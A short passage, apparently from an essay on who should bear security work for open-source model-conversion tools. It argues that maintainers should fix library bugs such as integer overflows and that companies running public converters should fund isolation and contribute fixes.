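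Users can't realistically do all of the work. Someone converting a model on a laptop can use a container, but won't build separate programs for fetching, checking and publishing. They also can't correct an integer overflow in a library they didn't write. Maintainers should fix such errors even if their policy tells users to use a sandbox, because only maintainers can fix them for everyone.

A company that runs a public converter chose to accept files from strangers, and it is better able to pay for isolation. It should also contribute tests and fixes to the open-source tools it depends on. Otherwise, volunteers have to handle security reports for services whose operators could pay for more of the work.
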